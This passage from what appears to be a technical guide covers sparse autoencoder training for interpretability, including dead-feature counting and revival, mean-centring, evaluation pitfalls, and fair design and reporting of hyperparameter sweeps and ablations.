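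Ghost gradients, which Jermyn and Templeton at Anthropic described in *Ghost Grads* in January 2024, keep a dead feature's weights and add a term to the loss. At each training step, the program does the following:

1. Compute the residual $\mathbf{r} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$, the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct.
2. Run the SAE again with only the dead features, replacing ReLU with an exponential function. The exponential is always positive and always rising, so every dead feature gets a gradient.
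3. Scale the output to half the length of the residual.
4. Measure the squared error between this output and the residual.
5. Scale that error to the size of the ordinary reconstruction loss and add it to the total.

The extra term pushes dead features to fire and to point towards whatever the SAE is missing. A feature counted as dead after 2 million tokens without firing. The method roughly doubled the computation needed to train the SAE.

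AuxK, from Gao and colleagues, is a cheaper version of the same idea. The program takes the dead features with the largest encoder outputs, typically 512 of them, and uses them to build a reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ of the residual. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L} + \alpha\,\|\mathbf{r} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\|_2^2$$

where $\alpha$ is usually 1/32. This adds only about 10% to the computation, because both terms can share the encoder's work. Gao and colleagues found that training was not very sensitive to $\alpha$ or to the number of dead features used. In very large runs the extra term occasionally came out as an invalid number, and they set it to zero on those steps to stop the run from collapsing. Someone who wrote their own version from the formula alone would not know to do this.

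The number of dead features can also affect the loss directly. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, all the runs in a group share one weight on the auxiliary term, which depends on how many features are dead across the whole group. Rerunning one SAE alone could therefore give a different weight. The effect was probably small here, since no run had more than 3 dead features out of 16,384 at the recorded checkpoints.

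### How ghost gradients lost their advantage

Ghost gradients looked like a clear improvement in January 2024, when Jermyn and Templeton reported very few dead features, often none, and results at least as good as resampling for the same number of live features. The method doubled the computation, but this seemed worthwhile because very large SAEs could have more than half their features dead even with resampling.

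A month later, Tom Conerly, a member of the same team, reported a bug in the team's code. For the first part of training, the program had marked every feature as dead, so it applied the extra term to the whole SAE. When the team removed the bug, the loss got worse, even with the ghost term left out of the comparison, so some of the benefit had come from pushing features that weren't dead. Conerly also reported that the method helped a lot on one-layer language models but made little difference in early experiments on larger ones.

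Google DeepMind's interpretability team replicated the method and found it worse than resampling. Multiplying the extra term by the share of features that were dead made it competitive. This may have helped because, in Anthropic's description, the term is as large as the reconstruction loss whether one feature is dead or thousands are. The team still saw no compelling reason to stop using resampling as its default. A group that correctly followed the January description would not have reproduced the bug, and might have lost some of the benefit as a result.

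In March 2024, the Anthropic team wrote that after bug fixes and other changes to its training, several earlier improvements no longer made a meaningful difference. The January and February posts on ghost gradients now refer to that notice. By April, Conerly and colleagues had dropped both ghost gradients and resampling after seeing no improvement in loss from either. Without these techniques, less than 1% of their features were dead.

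Logging the dead count from the first step would have revealed the bug, since the count would have started at 100%. A counting rule also needs to cover the period before the first window is complete. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* counts no feature as dead until the SAE has trained on 10 million activations.

### Published definitions

Under the most common rule, a feature is dead if it doesn't fire over 10 million tokens. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used this rule for three SAEs trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. About 2% of features were dead in the SAE with 1 million features, 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the one with 34 million. Despite having the highest percentage of dead features, the largest SAE had by far the most live ones, about 11.7 million, compared with 2.7 million in the middle one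 and 1.0 million in the smallest.

*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) uses the same number of tokens but trains one SAE on all of a language model's layers at once. A feature counts as alive if it fires at any layer, so in a six-layer model, 10 million tokens give it 60 million chances to fire.

A configuration file for one of these SAEs puts the rule differently. It lists `dead_steps_threshold` as 76 and `dead_threshold` as 0.001, with no batch size. Lawson and colleagues used batches of 131,072 tokens, and

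$$76 \times 131{,}072 = 9{,}961{,}472$$

so 76 steps is the 10-million-token rule, rounded down to a whole step. Anyone who loaded the file and trained with batches of 4,096 tokens would get a window of only 311,296 tokens.

The 0.001 appears to be an activation cut-off, below which a feature doesn't count as firing. In the SAELens tutorial, the similarly named `dead_feature_threshold` of 0.0001 appears to be a frequency. The tutorial gives no unit for its window of 1,000. If the unit is steps, the window covers 4.1 million tokens, and a feature needs about 410 firings to reach the threshold. If the unit is tokens, a single firing puts the feature at ten times the threshold.

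Two other definitions show how much the meaning of "dead" varies. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses artificial data, counts firings across 1 million samples and reports that some of its "dead" features do fire, but too rarely to be caught in that window. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, call a feature alive if its encoder and decoder directions have a cosine similarity above 0.1, regardless of how often it fires. In their SAEs, the similarities fell into two distinct groups, so the exact cut-off mattered little. However, a feature could pass this test without ever firing.

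| Work | A feature is dead after | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | 12,500 steps (102 million tokens) without firing | Resampling |
| Jermyn and Templeton, January 2024 | 2 million tokens without firing | Ghost gradients |
| Conerly and colleagues, April 2024 | 10 million samples without firing | Reporting |
| Templeton and colleagues | 10 million tokens without firing | Reporting |
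| Gao and colleagues | Typically 10 million tokens without firing | AuxK |
| Lawson and colleagues | 10 million tokens without firing at any layer | AuxK |
| Simon and colleagues | 256,000 examples in training, or 100,000 held-out examples | AuxK; reporting |
| *SynthSAEBench* | 1 million samples without firing | Reporting |
| *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* | 1,000 steps without firing | Resampling |
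| Jedryszek and Crook | Not based on firing: cosine of 0.1 or less | Choosing features to test |

### What a window can miss

Suppose a feature fires on each token with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that it stays silent for $N$ tokens, and so looks dead, is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

| How often the feature fires | 100,000 tokens | 1 million tokens | 10 million tokens | 100 million tokens |
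|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 100,000 tokens | 37% | 0.005% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| Once in 1 million | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | Almost 0 |
| Once in 10 million | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |

If an SAE had 1,000 features that each fired on average once in a million tokens, a researcher who checked 1 million tokens would report about 370 of them as dead. One who checked 10 million would most likely report none.

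Real features tend to fire in bursts, which makes them easier to miss. A feature for a rare language might fire 20 times in one passage and then not again for millions of tokens. If a feature that fires on an average of one in a million tokens always fires in groups of 20, the chance of missing it over 10 million tokens rises from 0.005% to 61%. Thorough shuffling reduces this problem during training, but not in a test on whole passages, so it is worth reporting the number of passages as well as the number of tokens.

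Simon and colleagues defend their shorter test by showing that the share of dead features levels off at about 100,000 examples for a range of models. That is good evidence for their own SAEs, which typically had 8,192 features with 64 active at a time, so the average feature fires about 780 times in 100,000 examples. In the largest SAE from Templeton and colleagues, fewer than 300 of 34 million features were active on a typical token, so the average feature would fire less than once in the same test. A wider SAE needs a longer test, unless the number of features active at a time grows in proportion.

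Wrongly counting a live feature as dead does more harm in training than in a report, especially with resampling, which erases whatever the feature had learned. With a window of 1,000 steps and 4,096 tokens per step, a feature that fires on one token in a million has only a 1.7% chance of staying silent through a given window. But a 100,000-step run contains 100 such windows, and if the program checks after each, it has about an 81% chance of erasing the feature at least once. With the 102-million-token window of Bricken and colleagues, the risk is practically zero. AuxK does less harm because a rare feature keeps its weights and only gets some extra gradient until it next fires. A window that works for AuxK may therefore be much too short for resampling.

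A long window also delays attempts to revive features that really are dead. In the 5-million-token runs of Ghosh and colleagues, a 10-million-token window would never have filled, so the program could not have flagged any feature as dead.

The count also depends on when researchers take it. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) reports that dead features took much longer to become active again in sparser SAEs, and that in some SAEs not all of them did. A high count after a short run may only mean that the SAE needed more training.

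### Features that are dead before training starts

The same recipe can give very different counts on different models. Simon and colleagues (ICML 2026) trained TopK SAEs on models of language, images, proteins and DNA, using the same design, width and sparsity and choosing each learning rate from the same range. Almost no features were dead on GPT-2, while 72% were on AlphaFold3. A comparison in the appendix gives 98% for AlphaFold3 after training, so the exact figure depends on the run. Within the protein model ESM3, the share ranged from under 20% to over 80% depending on the layer. A low dead count on one layer of one model is therefore weak evidence that a recipe will work elsewhere.

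Their explanation starts with the random initial weights. Before training, a feature fires if the sum $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ is above zero. With $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ as the average activation, the sum splits into a constant and a part that varies between tokens:

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} = \underbrace{\mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu}}_{\text{constant}} + \underbrace{\mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})}_{\text{varies}}$$

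If the constant is far enough below zero, no token can make the feature fire. Over $N$ tokens, the varying part rises at most about $C$ standard deviations above its average, where $C = \Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/N)$. Across features, the constants follow a normal distribution whose spread is $\gamma$ times that of the varying part. The share of features that never fire is therefore

$$P(\text{dead}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

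This is the formula from the discussion of warmup, where $C$ was 4.26 because Simon and colleagues checked 100,000 tokens. Checking a different number changes the answer:

| Tokens checked | $C$ | Dead at $\gamma = 2$ | Dead at $\gamma = 5$ | Dead at $\gamma = 15$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.72 | 3.1% | 23% | 40% |
| 100,000 | 4.26 | 1.7% | 20% | 39% |
| 1 million | 4.75 | 0.9% | 17% | 38% |
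| 10 million | 5.20 | 0.5% | 15% | 36% |

Simon and colleagues call the predicted rate insensitive to the number of tokens, which is fair when $\gamma$ is high. At $\gamma = 2$, however, checking 10 million tokens instead of 100,000 cuts the share of dead features by more than two thirds. The formula also assumes that the varying part follows a normal distribution. On one ESM3 layer, that part reached about 8 standard deviations instead of the expected 4.3, so some features that the formula counts as dead stayed alive.

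For a TopK SAE, where a feature must also rank among the $k$ largest, the formula gives about 94% dead at $\gamma = 5$ with 8,192 features and $k = 64$. Many of these features revive during training as the strongest features shrink and free up places in the top $k$. Features whose sums are always negative recover only as the SAE's bias approaches the average activation, which is slow when that average is large. In tests on artificial data with $\gamma$ of 30 or more, 75% to 90% of features were still dead after 2 million steps.

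Revival methods don't fix this. AuxK applies ReLU to the dead features first, so those with negative sums get no gradient from it. Ghost gradients reach them in principle, but they rely on an exponential, which is almost flat far below zero, and Simon and colleagues suspect the resulting gradient is too weak to matter. AuxK still helped on ESM3, apparently by stopping other features from dying during training.

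Mean-centring removes the constant part directly, either by subtracting the average activation from every input or by starting the SAE's bias at that average, which initially has the same effect. On ESM3's middle layer, about 75% of features were dead after ordinary training and about 25% with AuxK, but almost none with centring. A centred SAE with 2,048 features also captured more of 187 known biological concepts than an uncentred one with 8,192 features (100 versus 73).

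"Mean-centred" does not specify which centre was subtracted. By default, Simon and colleagues used the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations, because a few extreme tokens can pull the ordinary mean far from the rest. On one layer of the image model DINOv3-B, 58% of features were dead at the start of training without centring. Subtracting the ordinary mean raised this to 92%, and subtracting the geometric median lowered it to zero.

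Centring also does not always prevent dead features. On the DNA model Evo1, 73% of features were still dead at the start, because nearly all the variation in its activations lies in 4 of 4,096 directions. Features can also die later. In an SAE trained on an image generator, none were dead at the start, but about 80% were by the end of the run with the highest sparsity coefficient. Centring therefore does not replace a sensible coefficient or sparsity warmup.

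### The ultralow-density cluster

Some features are neither clearly alive nor clearly dead. When Bricken and colleagues plotted how often each feature fired, they found that most features in their very wide SAEs formed a separate group that fired very rarely and had no obvious meaning. They called this group the ultralow-density cluster.

In Nanda's replication, these features had almost identical encoder directions, and the shared direction stayed the same when he changed the seed. Their decoder directions looked random. He checked the text on which they fired, among other things, and found no clear interpretation. Researchers often take a feature's reappearance across seeds as a sign that it is real, so this direction could easily have been mistaken for a discovery about the language model.

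In February 2024, Templeton, Batson and Henighan at Anthropic offered a more mundane explanation in *Dying Features in Dictionary Learning*. A small number of the language model's neurons are weakly active across the whole dataset. The SAE subtracted a bias from its input before encoding, so each of these neurons gave the encoder a steady nonzero value. An encoder weight of the opposite sign therefore acts like a negative bias, making the feature less likely to fire.

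If a feature never found a useful decoder direction, training pushes its activation down whenever it fires. The updates lower its bias, build up the weights that act as an extra negative bias, and shrink its other weights towards zero. Every such feature receives the same steady values, so they all end up with the same encoder direction. Their decoder directions stay unrelated because none of the features learned anything.

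On this account, the L1 penalty had made the features go dead before they became useful, and the shared direction was a by-product of SAE training. The evidence comes from an informal research note, though the team confirmed some of the predictions on larger models.

Counting only features that never fire as dead misses this kind of failure completely, as it did in Nanda's SAE. A frequency threshold catches it but may also discard rare, meaningful features. A histogram of firing rates shows the cluster without requiring a choice between the two rules.

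### Scores that leave out dead features

Many papers score features with automated interpretability. A language model reads passages on which a feature fires and writes a description, and a second model uses the description to predict where the feature will fire. A dead feature has no such passages, so evaluators leave it out. The average score therefore covers only live features, so a reader also needs to know how many features are live.

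Jedryszek and Crook's results show how much this can matter. They trained SAEs with 16,384 features on a small language model, with and without an L2 penalty on the weights. All the features counted as alive without the penalty, but only 1,699 did with it. They sampled 300 live features from each SAE and found about the same average interpretability score for both. However, that average covers only features with valid descriptions, which were all 300 from the unpenalised SAE but only 185 from the penalised one.

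They then tested steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's activations while it writes. A language model judged whether the text's relation to the feature's concept had changed. The success rate was 6.3% for the ordinary SAE and 13.0% for the penalised one. Jedryszek and Crook state that this result applies only to live features with valid descriptions. Counting the excluded features as failures gives a very different picture:

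| Features included | Ordinary SAE | Penalised SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Live, with a valid description | 6.3% | 13.0% |
| All live features | 6.3% | 8.0% |
| All 16,384 features | 6.3% | 0.8% |

The lower two rows are worst cases, because some features without descriptions might have steered the model if anyone had tried them. Which row matters depends on the question. Someone looking for a feature to steer with can ignore the dead ones, but they matter if the goal is for an SAE to cover as many concepts as possible.

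The same problem affects comparisons between seeds. Jedryszek and Crook report that the share of live features that reappeared across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35% with the penalty. In the SAE with 1,699 live features, 35% is about 600, while 2% of 16,384 is about 330. The number of reappearing features may therefore have only doubled, even though their share rose more than tenfold.

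Leaving out dead features can also lower a score. In one of their experiments on images of handwritten digits, counting only live features raised the share that reappeared from 12.5% to 22.5%. In another, with a different penalty and different starting weights, it lowered the share from 3.2% to 0.6%.

Simon and colleagues avoid the ambiguity in one of their comparisons by plotting a score for all 8,192 features, from highest to lowest. The plot shows both how good the features are and how many there are. On ESM3, the scores drop to zero after about 1,500 features for the ordinary SAE and roughly 5,000 for the centred one.

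### Fields for the configuration

Because revival and reporting can follow different rules, each needs its own entries. Here is an example for a TopK SAE:

| Field | Revival during training | Reported count |
|---|---|---|
| Method | AuxK, 512 features, weight 1/32 | Not applicable |
| What counts as firing | Among the top $k$, with activation above 0 | Same |
| Observation window | 10 million tokens (76 steps of 131,072) | 10 million tokens from 20,000 passages |
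| Frequency threshold | None: one firing is enough | None: one firing is enough |
| Text | Training data | Held-out data |
| Tokens left out | Start-of-sequence tokens | Same |
| Timing | Every step, once the first window is full | Before training and at the end |

The configuration should record which tokens the dead-feature count leaves out, because a feature that fires only on start-of-sequence tokens will look dead if the count skips them. It should also record how the run centred its inputs. Any later score should come with the number of features tested, the number excluded and the reason for excluding them.

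Researchers can also publish how many times each feature fired, along with the total number of tokens they counted over. For an SAE with 16,384 features, that is a file of 16,384 whole numbers. Anyone can then apply a different frequency threshold, or draw the histogram, without running the SAE again.

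## Designing and reporting a parameter sweep

Researchers most often run a parameter sweep to find good values for settings such as warmup length or sparsity coefficient. They train SAEs with several values and compare the results. They also use sweeps to compare methods fairly, each at its own best settings, and to show how much a finding depends on a setting. For example, readers need to know if a feature for Arabic script appears at only one of six sparsity coefficients.

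How much of a sweep to report depends on its purpose. The best configuration is enough for sharing a good SAE, but a claim that one design beats another, or that a finding holds across settings, also requires publishing the runs that did worse.

### Grid, random and adaptive search

In a grid search, the researcher lists a few values for each setting and runs every combination. Grids are easy to describe and repeat, and with one or two settings they produce a readable curve or table. But each new setting multiplies the number of runs, so testing three values for each of ten settings would take 59,049 runs.

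A random search draws each value at random from a stated range. It suits sweeps over many settings, because often only a few of them matter and nobody knows in advance which. If the sparsity coefficient matters and the learning rate barely does, a three-by-three grid tests only three sparsity coefficients, while nine random runs test nine. For settings that span several orders of magnitude, the draws should be uniform on a log scale. If learning rates were drawn uniformly between 0.00001 and 0.01, about 90% of them would be above 0.001.

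An adaptive search uses the results so far to choose the next run. Bayesian optimisation, the best-known kind, fits a statistical model to the finished runs and tries the values that look most promising. Bayesian optimisation beat random search in a 2020 competition that Turner, Eriksson and colleagues (2021) analysed in *Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning*. *A systematic study comparing hyperparameter optimization engines on tabular data* (2023) found that the best of eleven search tools were two to three times as fast as random search.

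That speed is useful when the only goal is a good configuration, but adaptive search can favour one side in a comparison of methods. In the 2023 tests, some tools seemed to specialise in certain learning algorithms. *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks* (2013) used random search instead, partly because an adaptive tool might favour whichever method best fits the tool's assumptions. It also describes a similar bias in hand tuning, since researchers are better at tuning methods they know and may try harder with methods they prefer. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) note in *Show Your Work* that hand tuning is also the least reproducible kind of search, because different people make different decisions.

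### A sweep of 54 runs

OSU NLP Group's *Sweeps*, a page of the documentation for the saev library, includes an example with three learning rates, three sparsity coefficients and six layers of an image model. Each configuration lists the layer twice, once for the training activations and once for the validation activations, which the program uses to test the SAE. The two have to match, so the example changes them together. A full grid would vary them separately:

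$$\underbrace{3 \times 3 \times 6 = 54}_{\text{layers paired}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{3 \times 3 \times 6 \times 6 = 324}_{\text{full grid}}$$

The full grid has 324 runs, not the 162 stated on the page. In 270 of them, the program would test an SAE on activations from the wrong layer. Researchers can also leave out pointless runs by letting one setting depend on another. A second example on the page tries lower learning rates for the widest SAE than for the narrower ones.

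Loading stored activations from disk takes longer than the training itself, so saev trains several SAEs at once on each batch. SAEs for different layers need different activations, so saev would split these 54 runs into six jobs of nine.

The sweep file doesn't fully describe the runs. An option typed on the command line overrides the file, so adding `--lr 5e-4` would still produce 54 runs, but with only 18 different combinations of settings. The program also raises the seed by one for each configuration, so a difference between two runs could come from the settings or the seed. Each run's resolved configuration would show the settings and seed it used.

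### Why researchers compare SAEs along a curve

An SAE can reconstruct its input better simply by using more features per token. In April 2024, Conerly and colleagues published results for SAEs with 131,072 features, including these:

| Source of activations | Sparsity coefficient | L0 | Normalised error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer model | 2 | 99.6 | 0.031 |
| One-layer model | 5 | 38.7 | 0.066 |
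| One-layer model | 10 | 20.1 | 0.131 |
| Four-layer model | 2 | 81.6 | 0.095 |
| Four-layer model | 5 | 33.2 | 0.163 |
| Four-layer model | 10 | 8.7 | 0.255 |

If one group published the first SAE and another published the third, the first would have less than a quarter of the third's error, even though both came from the same recipe. Researchers therefore train several SAEs of each design, plot reconstruction error against L0, and check whether one design's curve lies below the other's. Training one SAE of each design with the same sparsity coefficient isn't enough, because the same coefficient can produce a different L0 in each.

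Conerly and colleagues warn that even the curve can be misleading, because L0 can be unstable. In some cases, halving the number of features and training for twice as long changed the error by less than 1% but lowered L0 by 30%. On the four-layer curve above, reducing L0 by 30% from 33 would normally raise the error by roughly 15%. A change that barely affected the training loss would therefore look like a large improvement on the plot. The team instead looked for changes that consistently lowered the loss by at least 1% across sparsity coefficients, SAE sizes and language models. However, losses are comparable only between runs with the same coefficient.

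### SAEBench as a sweep

*SAEBench* trained more than 200 SAEs on two language models. The sweep covered seven designs, three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features) and six target values of L0, doubling from 20 to 640. All the SAEs trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. Designs that set $k$ directly could match the target L0, but those with a sparsity penalty could only come close.

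The team kept the remaining settings fixed, including a learning rate of 0.0003. This makes the runs easy to compare, but it may favour designs that suit that learning rate. Because the team fixed the number of tokens, wider SAEs got more computation.

The reconstruction curve was a poor guide to other qualities. Matryoshka SAEs train nested groups of features, each of which has to reconstruct the input by itself. They ranked fifth of the seven designs on reconstruction at an L0 below 100, but generally did best on five of the eight metrics at an L0 of 40 to 200. The best L0 also depended on the task. *SAEBench* recommends comparing designs at several L0 values between 20 and 200, and suggests 50 to 150 as a reasonable compromise for general use.

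Two of the metrics that favoured Matryoshka SAEs are now in doubt. Spurious correlation removal measures how much of the bias deliberately built into a classifier disappears when researchers switch off a few features. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether switching off the features for one category affects only that category. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that scores on both could fall as an SAE trained for longer. On artificial data with known features, a perfect SAE scored below 11 of 35 trained ones on spurious correlation removal. Chanin, who also worked on *SAEBench*, recommends dropping both metrics. Even a sweep that holds every training setting constant can select the wrong SAE if the score doesn't measure quality.

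### When better reconstruction means worse features

Comparing SAEs along a curve assumes that lower error at the same L0 is better. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show that this can be false when L0 is too low.

A simplified case shows why. Suppose an SAE has used up its allowance of active features on a token where feature A fires, so it can't also use feature B. B is present, with strength 1, on a share $p$ of the tokens where A fires and a share $q$ of all tokens. The SAE's bias can supply a constant amount $q$ of B's direction. If A's own direction also includes an amount $t$ of B's, the expected squared error from B on A's tokens is

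$$p\,(1 - q - t)^2 + (1-p)\,(q + t)^2$$

This is smallest at $t = p - q$. If A and B are unrelated, $p$ equals $q$ and training mixes no B into A. If they occur together more often than chance, training mixes some of B into A, and if they do so less often than chance, it mixes in a negative amount.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found this pattern in artificial data with five features, two of which were active on average. They started one SAE with the correct features but set its L0 to 1.8 instead of 2, and training moved it away from those features. In a larger test, with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, they set L0 to 5 and compared a trained SAE with one that had the correct features. The trained SAE's error was 2.73 and the correct one's was 4.88, so the wrong SAE would have looked better on a plot of error against L0.

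Nobody knows the true L0 for a real language model, so the researchers instead measure the average absolute similarity between pairs of decoder directions, because mixed features tend to overlap more. On artificial data, this measure was lowest at the true L0. On one layer each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. The SAEs were also best at classifying text with a few features when L0 was roughly 200. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100.

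The evidence that an L0 of about 200 suits these layers is suggestive but not conclusive. In the Gemma SAEs, the measure stayed nearly flat over a wide range of higher values, and the researchers recommend the measure mainly for ruling out an L0 that is clearly too low. A single L0 may also be too high for some features and too low for others. Still, a sweep from 20 to 200 would stop where these SAEs did best, so it is safer to include some higher values, as *SAEBench* did.

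### The best run is partly lucky

Suppose a researcher tries 20 configurations that are all equally good, so their scores differ only by chance. The highest score will still look better than average. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the expected lead depends on the number of runs:

| Runs | Expected lead of the best run, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
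| 20 | 1.87 |
| 50 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

If a researcher tests each of the 20 scores separately against the true average, using a one-sided test at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. Unequal effort causes a similar problem. If a new method gets 20 runs and the baseline gets 5, the new method's best score will be about 0.7 standard deviations higher on average, even if the two methods are identical.

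In his audit, for example, Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs with three seeds each. On several metrics, a different variant scored best with each seed, so a researcher who ran the sweep with one seed would have picked a variant largely by chance. The rankings from different metrics were also almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.08, so a researcher who chose the metric after seeing the results could make a case for almost any variant.

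### Search ranges and budgets can decide the winner

Most of the evidence on this problem comes from comparisons of optimisers. In 2017, Wilson and colleagues reported that Adam and similar optimisers did worse on test data than simpler ones, such as momentum, which moves each weight along an average of recent gradients. They tuned the learning rate and its decay but left Adam's other constants at their defaults.

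One of those constants is $\epsilon$, the small number in the denominator of Adam's update. If $\epsilon$ is much larger than $\sqrt{v}$, the update becomes

$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon} \approx -\frac{\eta}{\epsilon}\,m$$

which is essentially momentum with a learning rate of $\eta/\epsilon$. With enough tuning, Adam should therefore never do worse than momentum. Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, tested whether this matters in practice. Using Wilson and colleagues' code and search ranges on an image classifier, they got the original ranking. When they also tuned $\epsilon$ and the momentum constant, all four optimisers had nearly the same test error. Across four other tasks, the best values of $\epsilon$ spanned ten orders of magnitude. They concluded that the search range may be the most important single cause of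 the rankings in recent papers.

Dodge and colleagues showed that the number of runs can matter as much as the range. They ran 50 random trials each for two classifiers that rate the sentiment of movie reviews. With fewer than 10 trials, logistic regression, the simpler method, had the higher expected accuracy, but with more trials a neural network overtook it. They recommend reporting the expected best score for every budget up to the number of trials. If $\hat{P}(V \le v)$ is the share of finished runs that scored $v$ or less, the estimate for $n$ runs is

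$$\sum_v v\left[\hat{P}(V \le v)^n - \hat{P}(V < v)^n\right]$$

This needs no extra training, but it requires independent random trials, so it doesn't work for an adaptive search. In *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020), Tang, Lee and colleagues proved that the estimate is biased downward, and they supplied an unbiased version. The original formula in effect draws $n$ runs with replacement. With 20 finished runs and $n = 20$, the draw includes the best run only 64% of the time.

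Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, used the term "hyperparameter deception" for cases where different search ranges lead to opposite conclusions. They repeated the comparison of Adam with simpler optimisers and again reversed the conclusion by tuning $\epsilon$. They point out that significance tests don't prevent this, because they measure the variation between runs, not the effect of choosing different ranges. They propose splitting a random search into several groups of trials and accepting only conclusions that every group supports. This guards against inconsistent conclusions, within a stated limit on computing time, but doesn't guarantee that the conclusion is true.

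Later work supports the main argument. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) ran the same optimisers with different search ranges and found that the range had a large effect. But it also found that wide ranges can put a method at a disadvantage, because many trials land on bad values. Widening every range is therefore fair only if the budget is large enough to search it. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and Ma (2025) compared proposed replacements for AdamW, a variant of Adam, after tuning each one carefully. Earlier papers had reported speedups of 1.4 to 2 times, but Wen, Hall and Ma found a speedup of only about 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters. Rankings could also flip late in training as the learning rate fell, so comparisons of unfinished runs were unreliable.

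None of these studies used SAEs, so they don't show how often SAE comparisons go wrong. But an SAE comparison has the same weakness if researchers tune their own design but copy the baseline's settings from an older paper.

### What to publish with a sweep

A fair comparison of two SAE designs might include a summary like this, with invented numbers:

| Field | BatchTopK | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|
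| Learning rates searched | 0.00003 to 0.003, log scale | Same |
| Sparsity settings searched | $k$ from 40 to 640 | Coefficient from 1 to 50 |
| How the researchers chose the ranges | 10 pilot runs | 10 pilot runs |
| Search runs | 40 | 40 |
| Failed runs | 1 | 4 |
| Rule for choosing the winner | Lowest error on validation text, at five stated values of L0 | Same |
| Final result | Five new seeds per winner, on separate test text | Same |

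The ranges need an explanation because, as *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) argues, even a perfectly reproducible search can support a brittle conclusion. Choi and colleagues published both their initial and final ranges, and checked that the best values were not near the edges. If the best learning rate is the highest one tested, a higher one might be better.

A report should count failed runs because users of the method will also spend compute on them. Choi and colleagues continued each search until a fixed number of runs had finished without an invalid loss. This rule is reasonable, but it gives a method that fails half the time twice as many attempts as one that never fails, so readers need to know the total number of runs. Leaving failed runs out of the formula from Dodge and colleagues would also make the method look better than it is.

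The winning configuration may happen to suit the validation text, or it may have had a lucky seed. Evaluating it on separate test text addresses the first problem, and retraining it with new seeds addresses the second. Scores from the search shouldn't count towards the final result, because the researchers chose the winner for its high score.

A sweep of small SAEs is affordable. At the price Karvonen gives, about 20 cents for an SAE with 16,000 features, 54 runs cost about $11. Evaluation can cost more than training, because on the same type of graphics processor, training one of these SAEs takes about an hour and the full *SAEBench* evaluation takes nearly two.

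Very large SAEs take too much compute to sweep directly, so the Anthropic team varied the number of features and training steps in smaller runs and extrapolated the trends. They caution that tuning the learning rate at the same time might change those trends.

### An ablation holds only for the settings around it

In an ablation, a researcher changes or removes one part of a recipe, keeps the rest the same, and attributes any difference in the result to that part. That difference can depend on the rest of the recipe. Suppose a recipe has two ways of preventing dead features. Without either, 30% of features die; with one or both, 2% die. Removing just one makes no difference, so ablating them one at a time would make both look useless. A sweep over all four combinations would show that the recipe needs at least one of them.

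Anthropic's advice on training SAEs changed in this way several times. In February 2024, the interpretability team listed changes that improved training, including changes to Adam's $\beta_1$ and to pruning (which usually means deleting parts of a network that contribute little). A notice on the February post now says that the team's views on both have changed, and refers readers to the same March 2024 update that withdrew the advice on ghost gradients after bug fixes and other changes to training. The April 2024 and January 2025 recipes both set $\beta_1$ to 0.9, the usual value.

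The original results may well have been correct for the recipe used at the time. But someone who adds the February changes to a later recipe has no evidence that they help. The posts don't report which other changes made the February ones unnecessary.

A penalty based on the tanh function followed the opposite path. An L1 penalty keeps pushing down on a feature however strongly it fires, so the SAE tends to underestimate strong activations. The February 2024 update describes a test of this alternative:

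$$\frac{A}{B}\tanh(B f_i), \qquad \text{with slope } A\,\text{sech}^2(B f_i)$$

The penalty's slope is $A$ for a feature that barely fires, as with an L1 penalty. The slope falls to 1% of $A$ at $f_i = 3/B$, so the penalty has almost no effect on strong activations. SAEs trained with this penalty preserved more of the language model's performance at the same L0, often by a wide margin. But their features were much harder to interpret, and many more of them fired very often, some on more than 10% of inputs. The team varied $A$ and $B$ widely but couldn't fix the problem, so they set the method aside.

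In January 2025, Conerly and colleagues published a recipe that uses a tanh penalty. By then the team had also switched from ReLU to JumpReLU, multiplied each activation by the length of its decoder column inside the penalty, changed the starting weights, extended sparsity warmup to the whole run, and added a small loss term for features that don't fire. Any one or combination of these changes might have made the tanh penalty usable, and no published ablation isolates the cause. The post doesn't report how often the features fire, so readers can't tell whether the earlier problem with the tanh penalty persists.

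A researcher could test the five changes by starting from the 2025 recipe and restoring the older choices one at a time and in pairs. Testing every combination would take 32 runs per seed, before any tuning.

### Sweeps run by AI agents

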